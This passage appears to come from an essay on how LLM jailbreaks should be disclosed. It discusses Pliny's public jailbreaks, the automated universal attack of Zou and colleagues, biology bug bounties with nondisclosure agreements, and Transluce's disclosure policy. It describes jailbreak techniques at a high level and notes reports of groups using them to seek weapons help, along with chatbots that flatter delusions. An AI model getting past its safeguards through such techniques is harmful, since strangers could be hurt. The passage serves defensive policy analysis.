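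In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny hoped that jailbreaks would show people what current AI can do and persuade them that guardrails are mostly futile. Pliny also mentioned transparency, freedom of information and a wish to avoid future conflict between humans and sentient AI. Pliny greatly enjoyed jailbreaking too, and at the time liked the jailbreak of Claude Opus best because the model could be so creative and funny.

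In *elder-plinius*, a note on a podcast interview with Pliny, Downes (2025) highlights the more political question of whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI. People who believe guardrails do this have a reason to publish jailbreaks that has little to do with security. Bugtraq's contributors generally wanted companies to fix the flaws they posted, but someone who sees safeguards as censorship would consider a lasting fix a defeat and would most like developers to give up on safeguards. Pliny's remarks to VentureBeat lean toward this view, so developers may reasonably doubt that they and Pliny are working toward the same end, even when they learn something from the posts.

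The censorship argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. An adult novelist has a fair complaint if a model refuses to write a murder scene. It's much harder to justify a complaint about a model that won't help someone make a nerve agent, since strangers would be the ones harmed. A public jailbreak that works on both kinds of request would help the novelist, but it would also help someone trying to make the weapon.

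Developers have mostly responded by removing jailbreaks where they could and disputing the others. In May 2024 Pliny released a custom version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in, and OpenAI soon took it down for violating its policies. Anthropic disputed Pliny's June 2026 claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) adds that Pliny later posted an alleged system prompt for the model, which Anthropic did not confirm as authentic.

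Publicity didn't settle much in this dispute, which is a fair test of the claim that it can. Readers saw alarming screenshots and a denial, and few of them could judge whether the outputs would help a criminal. 0DIN blames Pliny's post for the government order that took Fable 5 out of service that month. But *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement, which describes a different and narrower jailbreak that someone had shared with the government.

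### Attack papers and their code

Academic researchers publish attacks so that other scientists can check their results and people who build safeguards have something to test them on. Researchers therefore often release their code with the paper, and a paper without code may be less likely to be accepted or noticed.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in July 2023, did the most to establish the habit of publishing language model jailbreaks openly. It showed that a computer could search for jailbreaks automatically on open-weight models, and that many of those jailbreaks also worked on closed models. Zou and his colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before releasing the paper and the code.

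Zou and colleagues published their jailbreak techniques while acknowledging that the work could help people generate harmful content. They argued that the techniques were straightforward, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would have found them. They also thought the immediate harm would be small, because handmade jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They hoped publication would make the dangers clear before people came to rely more on these models.

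Telling developers about the attacks before publication did not stop all of them from working. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published on July 27, 2023, Willison (2023) tried one of the published attacks on ChatGPT and found that it worked as described. Willison also quoted a passage from the paper expressing doubt that developers could ever fully fix the problem. If no complete fix is coming, a long embargo is less useful, but publication also gives attackers a tool that may keep working in some form for years.

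Defenders used the release. Within three months, Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published SmoothLLM, a defense designed to detect and blunt this kind of attack, and tested it against Zou and colleagues' method. They could have asked for the code privately, but a student at a less famous university might not have received an answer, and private sharing gives established researchers a say over who may study their work. Three of the 2023 paper's authors later founded Gray Swan, which now runs jailbreaking contests for developers.

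Open research can also explain why an attack works, which is more useful to developers than another example. Willison describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who traced some attacks to models' difficulty in telling their own text from a user's. Changing the style of the attacking text while keeping its meaning reduced the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

Some researchers describe a jailbreak but withhold the prompt. *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal* gives a high-level description of a universal jailbreak that its author came upon after working on monitoring systems in August 2025. Before publishing, the author began reporting it in September to developers that had a way to receive reports. Because the jailbreak combined public techniques, the author still worried that a malicious reader might reconstruct it. Such a post warns people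 about the problem, but a skeptical reader can't test the claim, and someone building a defense has less to work with.

Zou and colleagues argued that releasing their attack code would do little immediate harm, but they expected the risks to grow as people adopted language models more widely. Models in 2026 can do far more than the ones they attacked, so a researcher who releases similar code today can't simply cite the 2023 decision as a precedent. Their claim that a dedicated team would find the method anyway has held up better, at least for attacks that experts can develop in hours.

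### Who gains most from a published jailbreak

Critics answer that they worry less about dedicated teams than about the far larger number of people who couldn't have found the jailbreak themselves but can use it once it is published. The risk is especially high with language models because the attack is often just text, which people can paste into a chat window without understanding why it works.

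Publishing a jailbreak prompt tends to help beginners more than experts, since beginners can use it immediately and experts probably have alternatives. A recent release of iPhone attack code worked the other way. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published working code for attacking a flaw in some older iPhone chips. No update can repair the flaw because it is in the chips' permanent startup code. The firm wrote in *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) that it wanted to document the flaw's real-world impact, add to public understanding and show that even fairly recent chips had such weaknesses. It advised owners to move to newer hardware. According to IntoMobile's *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (2026), the release gave skilled researchers, government agencies and their contractors a documented starting point, but did not make older iPhones easy targets for anyone with a USB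 cable.

Supporters of openness can reasonably reply that a beginner doesn't need a public jailbreak if someone skilled will sell access to a private one. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Keeping methods secret may leave the criminal market well supplied while honest users go on trusting the safeguards. Still, some people who would paste a free prompt on impulse won't go to the trouble of finding a seller and paying.

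The best evidence from ordinary software supports parts of both positions. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. So some skilled attackers already had the method, but the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure.

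The study included only flaws that attackers knew of first, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The rise after disclosure may also be larger than it would be for a closed model, which the developer can fix without waiting for users to install an update. This difference matters only if the developer has a fix.

Developers could use their existing logs to help determine whether publishing a jailbreak gives attackers something new. After a jailbreak becomes public, the developer can count the accounts that used the same technique before publication. Heavy earlier use would support the claim that attackers already had it. If almost no accounts used it before publication and thousands did afterward, that would support the critics, but only if some of those people asked for something dangerous, since many would be trying it out of curiosity. The developer would also need to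 check whether dangerous requests rose overall, because people may have switched from one jailbreak to another.

Testing whether publicity speeds up fixes would require comparing fix times for published jailbreaks and privately reported ones of similar severity. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would collect suitable data on the private reports. Nobody could run the same comparison for open-weight models, because no developer sees the logs.

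## The case for keeping jailbreaks confidential

Some people think that certain jailbreaks should stay secret even after the developer has fixed them, mainly those that get a model to help with biological or chemical weapons. A fix can stop the model from giving the same help again, but anyone who has the instructions the model already wrote can still use them. Supporters of coordinated disclosure and of full disclosure, by contrast, generally expect a flaw to become public, though they disagree about when to publish it.

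### Information hazards

This worry is usually called an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition leaves out false information, whose dangers are more obvious.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person could develop without being given the details. One example was the idea of using fission to make a bomb. Proof that such a bomb works would also encourage anyone trying to build another. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which information is especially dangerous, even if all of it is already public. People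 who want to do harm have many options and may not know which are promising, so a list of society's worst weaknesses would save them a lot of searching.

Zou and colleagues justified releasing their attack code partly on the grounds that handmade jailbreaks were already circulating. The attention hazard weakens this argument, because a jailbreak may go unnoticed on an obscure forum for months and become much more dangerous once a well-known researcher confirms that it works on questions about biology.

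A book about picking locks is also an information hazard, so meeting the definition isn't enough to justify secrecy. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. Suppression can also backfire. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, it became a bestseller. The case for confidentiality therefore depends on showing that weapons information is unusually dangerous and that defenders would gain little from its publication.

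Biologists have sometimes acted on this reasoning. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. A US government advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Two years later, scientists in California who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known antitoxin.

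These precedents offer limited support for secrecy. The advisory board reversed its recommendation within months, after the teams had revised their papers, and the journals published both papers, including their methods. Biologists haven't consistently withheld dangerous data either. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 flu virus were already public. Even the scientists who withheld details announced their findings, so biosecurity provides a better case for hiding the dangerous part of a discovery than for hiding all of it.

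Information about weapons can stay dangerous for longer than information about an ordinary software flaw. If a researcher describes a browser flaw a month after the maker fixed it, attackers can use it only against people who haven't updated. But instructions for making a pathogen more contagious could remain dangerous long after the developer had fixed the model that wrote them, because a vaccine can take months or years to develop and distribute, if anyone manages to develop one.

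Some of the people who would want such instructions are already using jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models so they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosives. Some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that a model has brought the group closer to such a weapon.

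### The technique, the prompt and the output

Someone who proposes keeping a jailbreak secret could mean the technique, the exact prompt or the harmful output. For example, a developer might train a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a user might get around this by rephrasing the question. The technique is rephrasing, the prompt is the wording that worked, and the output is the murderer's name. The developer can train the model to refuse the new wording, but anyone who has read the output still knows the name.

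When a jailbreak elicits weapons instructions, the case for secrecy is strongest for the output itself. The instructions are a data hazard, and fixing the model doesn't make them less dangerous. Few defenders need to read them, apart from the experts who check their accuracy, and hardly anyone in this debate wants to publish them. Barton-Cooper redacted the evidence of chemical-weapon instructions even when reporting it to the company whose model had produced them.

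A universal jailbreak prompt can do more damage than a single harmful output, because an attacker can keep using it to ask new questions. It becomes less dangerous if the developer fixes the model properly. After that, the main reason to keep the prompt secret is that it may still work on other developers' models, or a slightly changed version may work on the same model.

Other researchers most want to know the technique behind a jailbreak, since it may explain why a safeguard failed and help people build a better one. The technique is also an idea hazard, and how serious a hazard depends on how much the finder reveals. "I combined several known tricks" gives an attacker very little, but a careful explanation of which tricks, and in what order, may be nearly as useful as the prompt. *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal* expresses this worry even about its own high-level description.

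### What the biology bounties offer and forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic keep all of this secret in their bounties for biology jailbreaks, at least by default.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do this with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, had five questions, all on biology, and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI invited red-teamers from a vetted list and also considered new applicants.

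In July, OpenAI (2026) replaced these short contests with an ongoing private program for its most advanced models, starting with GPT-5.6. It doubled the top reward to $50,000 and may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a nondisclosure agreement. In both earlier versions, the agreement covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (completions are the model's answers). The July announcement doesn't describe the new agreement's scope.

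Anthropic has similarly raised its maximum bounty for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 under the current terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. People apply through HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for companies. Those accepted get free access to a model with the classifiers that protect Anthropic's latest system, along with a set of harmful questions about biology. To qualify, a jailbreak must work across a wide range of queries and produce highly specific information. Anthropic sets the payment at its sole discretion, using an internal grading scale for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

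Participants may tell people that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", the test questions, or details of the classifiers and models. They also may not name other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely, so a participant could still need permission to discuss their own jailbreak after Anthropic has published it.

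Neither company's public terms include an end date for the confidentiality requirement. The agreements participants sign may include one, but a researcher deciding whether to apply would have to assume the restriction is permanent.

Both companies have also narrowed the scope of their bounties, and the current terms of both programs mention only biology. OpenAI's 2025 questions included chemistry, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* sought jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the bounties as covering all four kinds of weapon, which now appears too broad. Under the current terms, someone who got Claude to explain how to make a nerve agent would probably not qualify for payment.

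Barton-Cooper and Gleave are too harsh on Anthropic when they say that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty, or won't sign the secrecy agreement, has nowhere to safely report this kind of jailbreak directly to a developer. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for reporting universal jailbreaks for biological threats, with no mention of payment or a secrecy agreement. The May 2026 policy for the company's ordinary security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, also gave an email address for reporting them. Anthropic didn't promise to reply to jailbreak reports sent either way, so these routes may be little better in practice than the address Barton-Cooper tried at SpaceXAI.

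OpenAI pays more for the best software flaws than for any jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 including bonuses. A universal biology jailbreak earns more than most critical flaws but less than a third of the maximum. Pay matters because a finder could sell a jailbreak to criminals, a risk that Anthropic has raised, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A researcher who gives up the right to publish also gives up most of the professional credit, so there is a case for paying more when the secrecy is permanent.

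### Why Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks has no such secrecy agreement and lets finders publish at an agreed time. In its security bounty, which covers flaws in its own software, Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish, though it asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations.

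The contrast with biology is partly justified, because many outputs of a cyber jailbreak lose their value to attackers over time. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a web server, the server's maker can fix it. When it announced the program, Anthropic gave the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been dangerous, but one that did so today would give attackers nothing new, since every security scanner detects it. Anthropic also endorses the security community's view that responsible publication of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That would be much harder to say of instructions for growing a pathogen, which few defenders could use.

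Some cyber outputs, such as ransomware written by a jailbroken model, may work for years against organizations with poor defenses. Still, the difference in how long cyber and biology outputs stay dangerous is large enough to justify stricter secrecy about biology outputs, and probably about the prompts that elicit them.

The danger of biological information doesn't justify the same secrecy about jailbreak techniques. A technique is a way of manipulating a model, and one that gets help with cyberattacks may also get help with biology. A researcher who reported such a technique through the cyber program could publish it on an agreed date. If they submitted it to the biology bounty instead, Anthropic could refuse permission indefinitely, even though the technique would reveal the same things about the model.

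### The dispute over nondisclosure agreements

Secrecy agreements were controversial in software before developers used them for jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the company might not pay. Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, argued in the 2025 talk *Everything Old Is New Again* that such agreements undermine the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, since some companies now accept reports only from people who agree to terms that can keep them from ever sharing what they found. Albert wants companies and bounty platforms to ban nondisclosure agreements, and advises researchers that not all of them are enforceable under contract law.

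Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the developer can fix it might lead to serious harm, and that nondisclosure agreements help prevent this. They object that the current agreements continue after the danger has mostly passed, and so protect companies' reputations more than the public. A developer that advertises strong safeguards benefits if the people who broke them can't say so.

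Some evidence supports this charge and some counts against it. The public heard that Anthropic's private bounty had turned up no jailbreak, a result any company would be happy to share. But OpenAI also disclosed the unflattering news that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A good test would be whether the companies regularly publish how many universal jailbreaks their biology bounties have turned up and how long the fixes took. These figures would barely help an attacker, so concern about misuse would be a poor reason to withhold them.

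The agreements may also stop researchers from warning other developers. If a prompt submitted to OpenAI's bounty also works on Gemini, the finder would naturally want to tell Google. But the agreements for OpenAI's earlier bounties covered all findings, and Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing any jailbreak outside the program without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, so a cautious researcher would probably say nothing. This part of the secrecy is hard to defend on public safety grounds, because Google can't block a prompt it doesn't know about and already has good reason to keep such a prompt from spreading.

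Some researchers may refuse to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were largely critical. Commenters objected that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One was interested in the subject but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A researcher who declines to sign can still publish on X, where the developer learns of the jailbreak at the same time as everyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products, as a reminder of what can happen when companies make excessive legal threats or break their promises. A handful of comments doesn't show how many capable researchers stay away, though, and some of those who do might have refused to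 report privately on any terms.

The companies' public terms don't address these objections. Anthropic says the agreement protects the program's confidentiality, which explains little. The companies' best answer is probably that nobody can be sure when a jailbreak is safe to discuss. A fix may block the submitted prompt but miss a close variation, and a published account of the technique would help attackers find it. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks gives this view some support, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score for how easily attackers could obtain it. The developers also have good reason to protect the test questions, because a leaked set would let future entrants prepare and would show outsiders which biological topics the company worries about most.

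This answer supports permanent secrecy about the questions and outputs, a long embargo on prompts, and caution about techniques. It doesn't justify requiring a researcher to get a company's permission to say, a year after a fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and roughly what kind of weakness it exploited.

The looser agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, with its exceptions for warning governments and other developers, would permit this. It would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed. Without the time limit, a developer could keep a researcher silent by never finishing the fix.

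It would be hard to decide what counts as a high-level description. Researchers who want credit will tend to include more detail than a developer worried about misuse or embarrassment wants. They could settle most cases by letting the developer comment on a draft, and an outside expert, perhaps at the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, could decide the remaining disputes. The same expert could confirm that the jailbreak had worked and that the outputs were dangerous, since readers couldn't check this without seeing the prompt.

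## The case that most jailbreaks are not security vulnerabilities

Supporters of coordinated disclosure, full disclosure and permanent secrecy mostly treat a jailbreak as a security flaw, and disagree about who should be told and when. Skeptics think most jailbreaks aren't security flaws. They accept that some jailbreaks are dangerous, but they see embargoes, advisories and bounties as practices developed for a different kind of defect.

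Security engineers traditionally ask whether a flaw threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning whether it lets someone read data without permission, change data without permission, or stop other people from using the system. Companies that sell AI products still rely heavily on this test. The disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues analyzed seldom accepted jailbreak reports, but they covered flaws framed in these terms 91% of the time and prompt injection 71% of the time.

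### A disputed policy instead of a specification

A banking app that shows customers each other's balances is clearly flawed because it departs from its specification, the description of what it should do. A language model has no comparable specification for harmful answers. Its developer has a policy, but the developer may revise it next month and other people can reasonably reject it. If one company's model explains how to pick a lock and another's refuses, neither is clearly defective.

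This vagueness also makes jailbreaks hard to study. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) compares them with older attacks on image classifiers. Those attacks succeeded if a tiny change to an image produced the wrong label, which anyone could check. A jailbreak's success depends on whether the answer is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Early jailbreak papers searched the model's answer for stock phrases, and researchers now usually ask a second language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it's harmless. A developer could also get a perfect score by using the same judge to filter its model's answers, even if the judge was inaccurate. People without expert training also judge answers poorly, since they can't tell whether bomb instructions would work.

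One reply is that the developer's policy can serve as the specification. If a company has written that its model must not do something, and a prompt makes the model do it, the model has a bug by the company's own standards. But that alone doesn't oblige an outsider to warn the company privately. The banking flaw harms customers whatever anyone thinks of the bank's rules, while a jailbreak can break the developer's rules and harm almost nobody, for example by making the model swear.

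The argument is much weaker for the worst cases, because hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a stranger make a nerve agent. It supports distinguishing among jailbreaks, but gives little reason to deny that any of them is a security problem.

### Nobody else's account

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has usually typed into their own account and received text that the developer didn't want them to have. They are in the same position as people who jailbreak their own phones, which breaks the manufacturer's rules but doesn't give them access to anyone else's photos.

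Google has relied on this point since October 2023, when it began paying outsiders for reports of flaws in its generative AI products. In early 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks "in your own session" but accepted hidden prompt injections that changed a victim's account. Google kept the exclusion when it opened a separate program for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward goes to attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps. Google explained that a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

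*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives the fullest account of Google's reasoning. Google's staff find it hard to assess how jailbreaks affect users, because a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. Brown and Jaycox concede that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that researchers had consistently asked Google to do more about them.

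However, the absence of a break-in can't fully explain the exclusion, because Google pays for some other reports that don't involve one. Its abuse rules offered up to $13,337 for what it calls abuse risks, which are ways of misusing a product's ordinary features, such as a technique for flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews. Those reviews harm the business and its customers, even though the person posting them need not enter anyone else's account. A jailbreak that helps someone poison a water supply would also harm people other than the user, and far more seriously.

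Skeptics are right that most jailbreaks aren't breaches in the traditional sense, which covers only harm to people whose accounts or data are on the system. But the likely victims of a jailbreak used to get help with weapons may never have used the model.

### No single defect to report

Google's other reasons concern what its staff could do with the reports. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. If two people submit differently worded prompts, its staff must decide whether they found the same flaw, and Brown and Jaycox say it's hard to write rules for this. They also say that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that it may be infeasible to prevent them all.

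A software flaw often comes from a particular mistake in the code. An engineer can correct the mistake and mark later reports of it as duplicates. A model learns from examples when to refuse, so no engineer can trace a gap in its refusals to a line of code. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 bounty terms that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

Even confirming a report can be difficult. Brown and Jaycox describe staff who follow a well-written report but can't get the same answer. The staff may have made a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the prompt may work only about once in a hundred tries.

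Google therefore uses reports about content for training. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that Google's in-product feedback tools record details such as the model's version, which safety teams use to diagnose the behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". This will disappoint a finder who expects a fix by a certain date, but it's a sensible use of the report if the cause is spread throughout the model.

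Developers have found ways around some of these difficulties when they consider the risk serious enough. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It excludes jailbreaks, and lists bypasses that only produce rude language or easily searchable information as examples of what it won't pay for. But OpenAI may reward other flaws that create a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It also pays for jailbreaks in its private biology bounties, where it judges success by a fixed set of questions and the first complete answer wins. Google had planned grants for researchers to study how to grade jailbreaks and identify duplicates.

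Duplicates and unreliable prompts are therefore reasons to design a bounty carefully. The more serious objection is that blocking a reported prompt does not remove the cause of the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but the two sides may mean different things by "fix", since a developer can block one technique without making the model generally harder to manipulate. Rando and colleagues say the available defenses are ad hoc and that nobody can formally analyze how much security they provide.

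### Which jailbreak papers are worth writing

If thousands of jailbreaks share one cause, researchers learn little from finding another. Rando makes this complaint in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay in the 2025 blog track of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Rando compares jailbreak research to work on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for higher scores, and thinks academics now pursue slightly higher success rates without understanding models any better.

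Rando still uses the language of security, describing refusal as a security feature and jailbreaks as a tool for evaluating it. On this view, the early papers did find a vulnerability, since they showed that people could get past refusals by manipulating their prompts. Rando also credits the automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, and work that used language models to find jailbreaks, with revealing vulnerabilities. Researchers still use Zou and colleagues' method to test models and mostly ignore its slightly improved successors.

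Rando summarizes most later papers as taking a method already known to work on certain models, altering it, and reporting a success rate 5% higher. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. After a famous article explained how to exploit the flaw, the work that mattered introduced fundamentally new kinds of attack, or defenses against them, and academics didn't write hundreds of papers that each added one more example.

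Rando's test for a new project is whether it will uncover an unknown vulnerability. In the version on ICLR's site, Rando adds that researchers should attack models or defenses that someone claims are robust, using requests that the developer's policy forbids. They can also study new kinds of system, such as agents. They shouldn't produce variations on known attacks, or show that a slightly altered attack gets past the latest patch, since such patches are already known to leave the underlying weakness in place.

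Rando is mainly worried about wasted effort, but the essay also has an ethical consequence. A researcher who publishes a working jailbreak puts other people at some risk, and normally justifies this by what scientists and defenders will learn. If they learn nothing, that justification fails. Trivial variations on known jailbreaks are sometimes of little use to attackers too, but an unoriginal prompt is useful to them as long as it works, and the developer may have blocked the older ones.

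The reported improvement may not be real either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses two jailbreaks with success rates of 65% and 40%. These rates depend on the particular attacks, how the systems were set up, and how success was defined. They don't by themselves show that one jailbreak is generally better, just as a higher recovery rate doesn't prove that a drug is better if the patients differed. A paper whose only contribution is a higher number could therefore publicize a working attack and leave readers unsure whether the improvement is real.

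Someone with an unoriginal jailbreak can still send it to the developer, who may find it useful as a test case, without writing a paper about it. Rando's test is also stricter than the public interest requires. If a company tells its customers that it has fixed a weakness, and a small change to the old attack gets past the fix, the customers would want to know, even though a specialist would learn nothing. A short notice that leaves out the prompt would be enough to inform them.

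One of the three replies Rando records from colleagues is that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should share responsibility. Rando agrees and suggests consulting outsiders while planning a project. That timing also matters for safety, because a conference reviewer can't withdraw a jailbreak that researchers have already posted online.

Others said that incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems. In any case, a student can learn from building a minor variation of a jailbreak without releasing the prompts.

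The remaining reply was that models are getting harder to break. Rando agreed in 2025 but attributed most of the improvement to closed systems with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to study what works. Every system had still been broken in some way. A paper showing that a new safeguard fails would pass Rando's test, so better safeguards may create more opportunities for worthwhile attack research.

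### Transluce's middle position

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI systems, accepts much of the skeptics' case but makes an exception for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* divides the problems its staff find into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that meets three conditions:

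- It is "clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable".
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift, meaning more help than they could get from other tools.
- A specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly carry it out.

Transluce generally tells the developer about ordinary software flaws and a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards before publishing, including universal jailbreaks and severe failures involving cyberattacks or biology. It usually publishes within 60 days, unless it and the developer agree on a delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

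Most of what Transluce studies falls under behavioral flaws, such as deception, hate speech and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to notify the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. For example, publicity might help consumers choose a safer product without giving attackers anything useful.

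The policy is meant to satisfy AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that test AI systems independently. According to SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, evaluators should get enough access to do the work properly, avoid conflicts of interest, control their own methods and conclusions, explain their results, and protect sensitive information. SecureBio lets developers see a report early and mark confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unflattering findings.

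Under requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. As Transluce describes it, the requirement doesn't specify how to sort vulnerabilities, so Transluce seems to have devised the two categories itself. If Transluce signs a nondisclosure agreement to get special access to a model, it promises only to follow the spirit of its disclosure policy as far as the agreement allows.

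A universal jailbreak might get a closed model to answer questions about biological weapons. Nearly everyone agrees that the model shouldn't answer, and malicious people could use the answers if they were accurate and hard to find elsewhere. The condition about a fix is harder to meet. The developer can probably block the technique, but if the skeptics are right, there is no specific fix for the underlying weakness. Transluce still counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so it presumably considers blocking the technique good enough.

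If the developer can't even block the technique, that condition would put the jailbreak outside the definition. Transluce's general practice of warning the developer first would then no longer apply, even though publishing the method would be more dangerous than if the developer could block it. Transluce avoids the worst outcome through a separate exception, which lets it withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good. It would be simpler to decide whether to keep the method private based on severity, and to use the prospect of a fix only to decide for how long.

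The 60-day limit still gives Transluce some leverage. If the developer does nothing, Transluce can announce that a universal jailbreak exists without releasing the details. It may also withhold advance notice from developers that offer researchers no safe harbor or have a record of retaliating against them. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers better, but the public would suffer much of the harm if a developer weren't warned about a weapons jailbreak.

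A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions is a different problem. Suppose a user believes the neighbors are sending coded messages through the television, and the chatbot agrees and offers to decode them. The user hasn't tried to get past a safeguard, so this isn't a jailbreak, and an attacker would gain little from reading about it. An embargo would mainly keep other users and their families from finding out, and the developer may need months of research to make the model less agreeable. Transluce would treat this as a behavioral flaw, and its factors favor publishing quickly, perhaps after a few days' notice so the developer can correct errors in the report.

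Behavioral flaws should not be considered less important than security vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and found that most of the incidents concerned content safety, while companies and academics focused on technical vulnerabilities.

Transluce's categories work less well when a behavioral flaw involves an attacker. Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioral flaw. If a chatbot does this to children unprompted, parents need to know immediately. If an adult could use a particular prompt to get the chatbot's help with grooming a child, publishing the prompt would help the adult, so the developer should hear first. Transluce can reach both answers by asking whether publicity would help malicious people, but a developer can't tell from the topic alone which answer to expect.

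## Do the hacker labels fit people who jailbreak models?

Transluce sorts flaws by the ways malicious people could use them, while the hat labels sort hackers by permission and intent. Both are usually easy to establish for a penetration tester, who has a signed contract listing the machines to attack, but much harder for someone typing into a chatbot.

### Five people with the same prompt

Suppose five people enter the same jailbreak prompt into the same closed model, and each gets an answer that the safeguards should have blocked.

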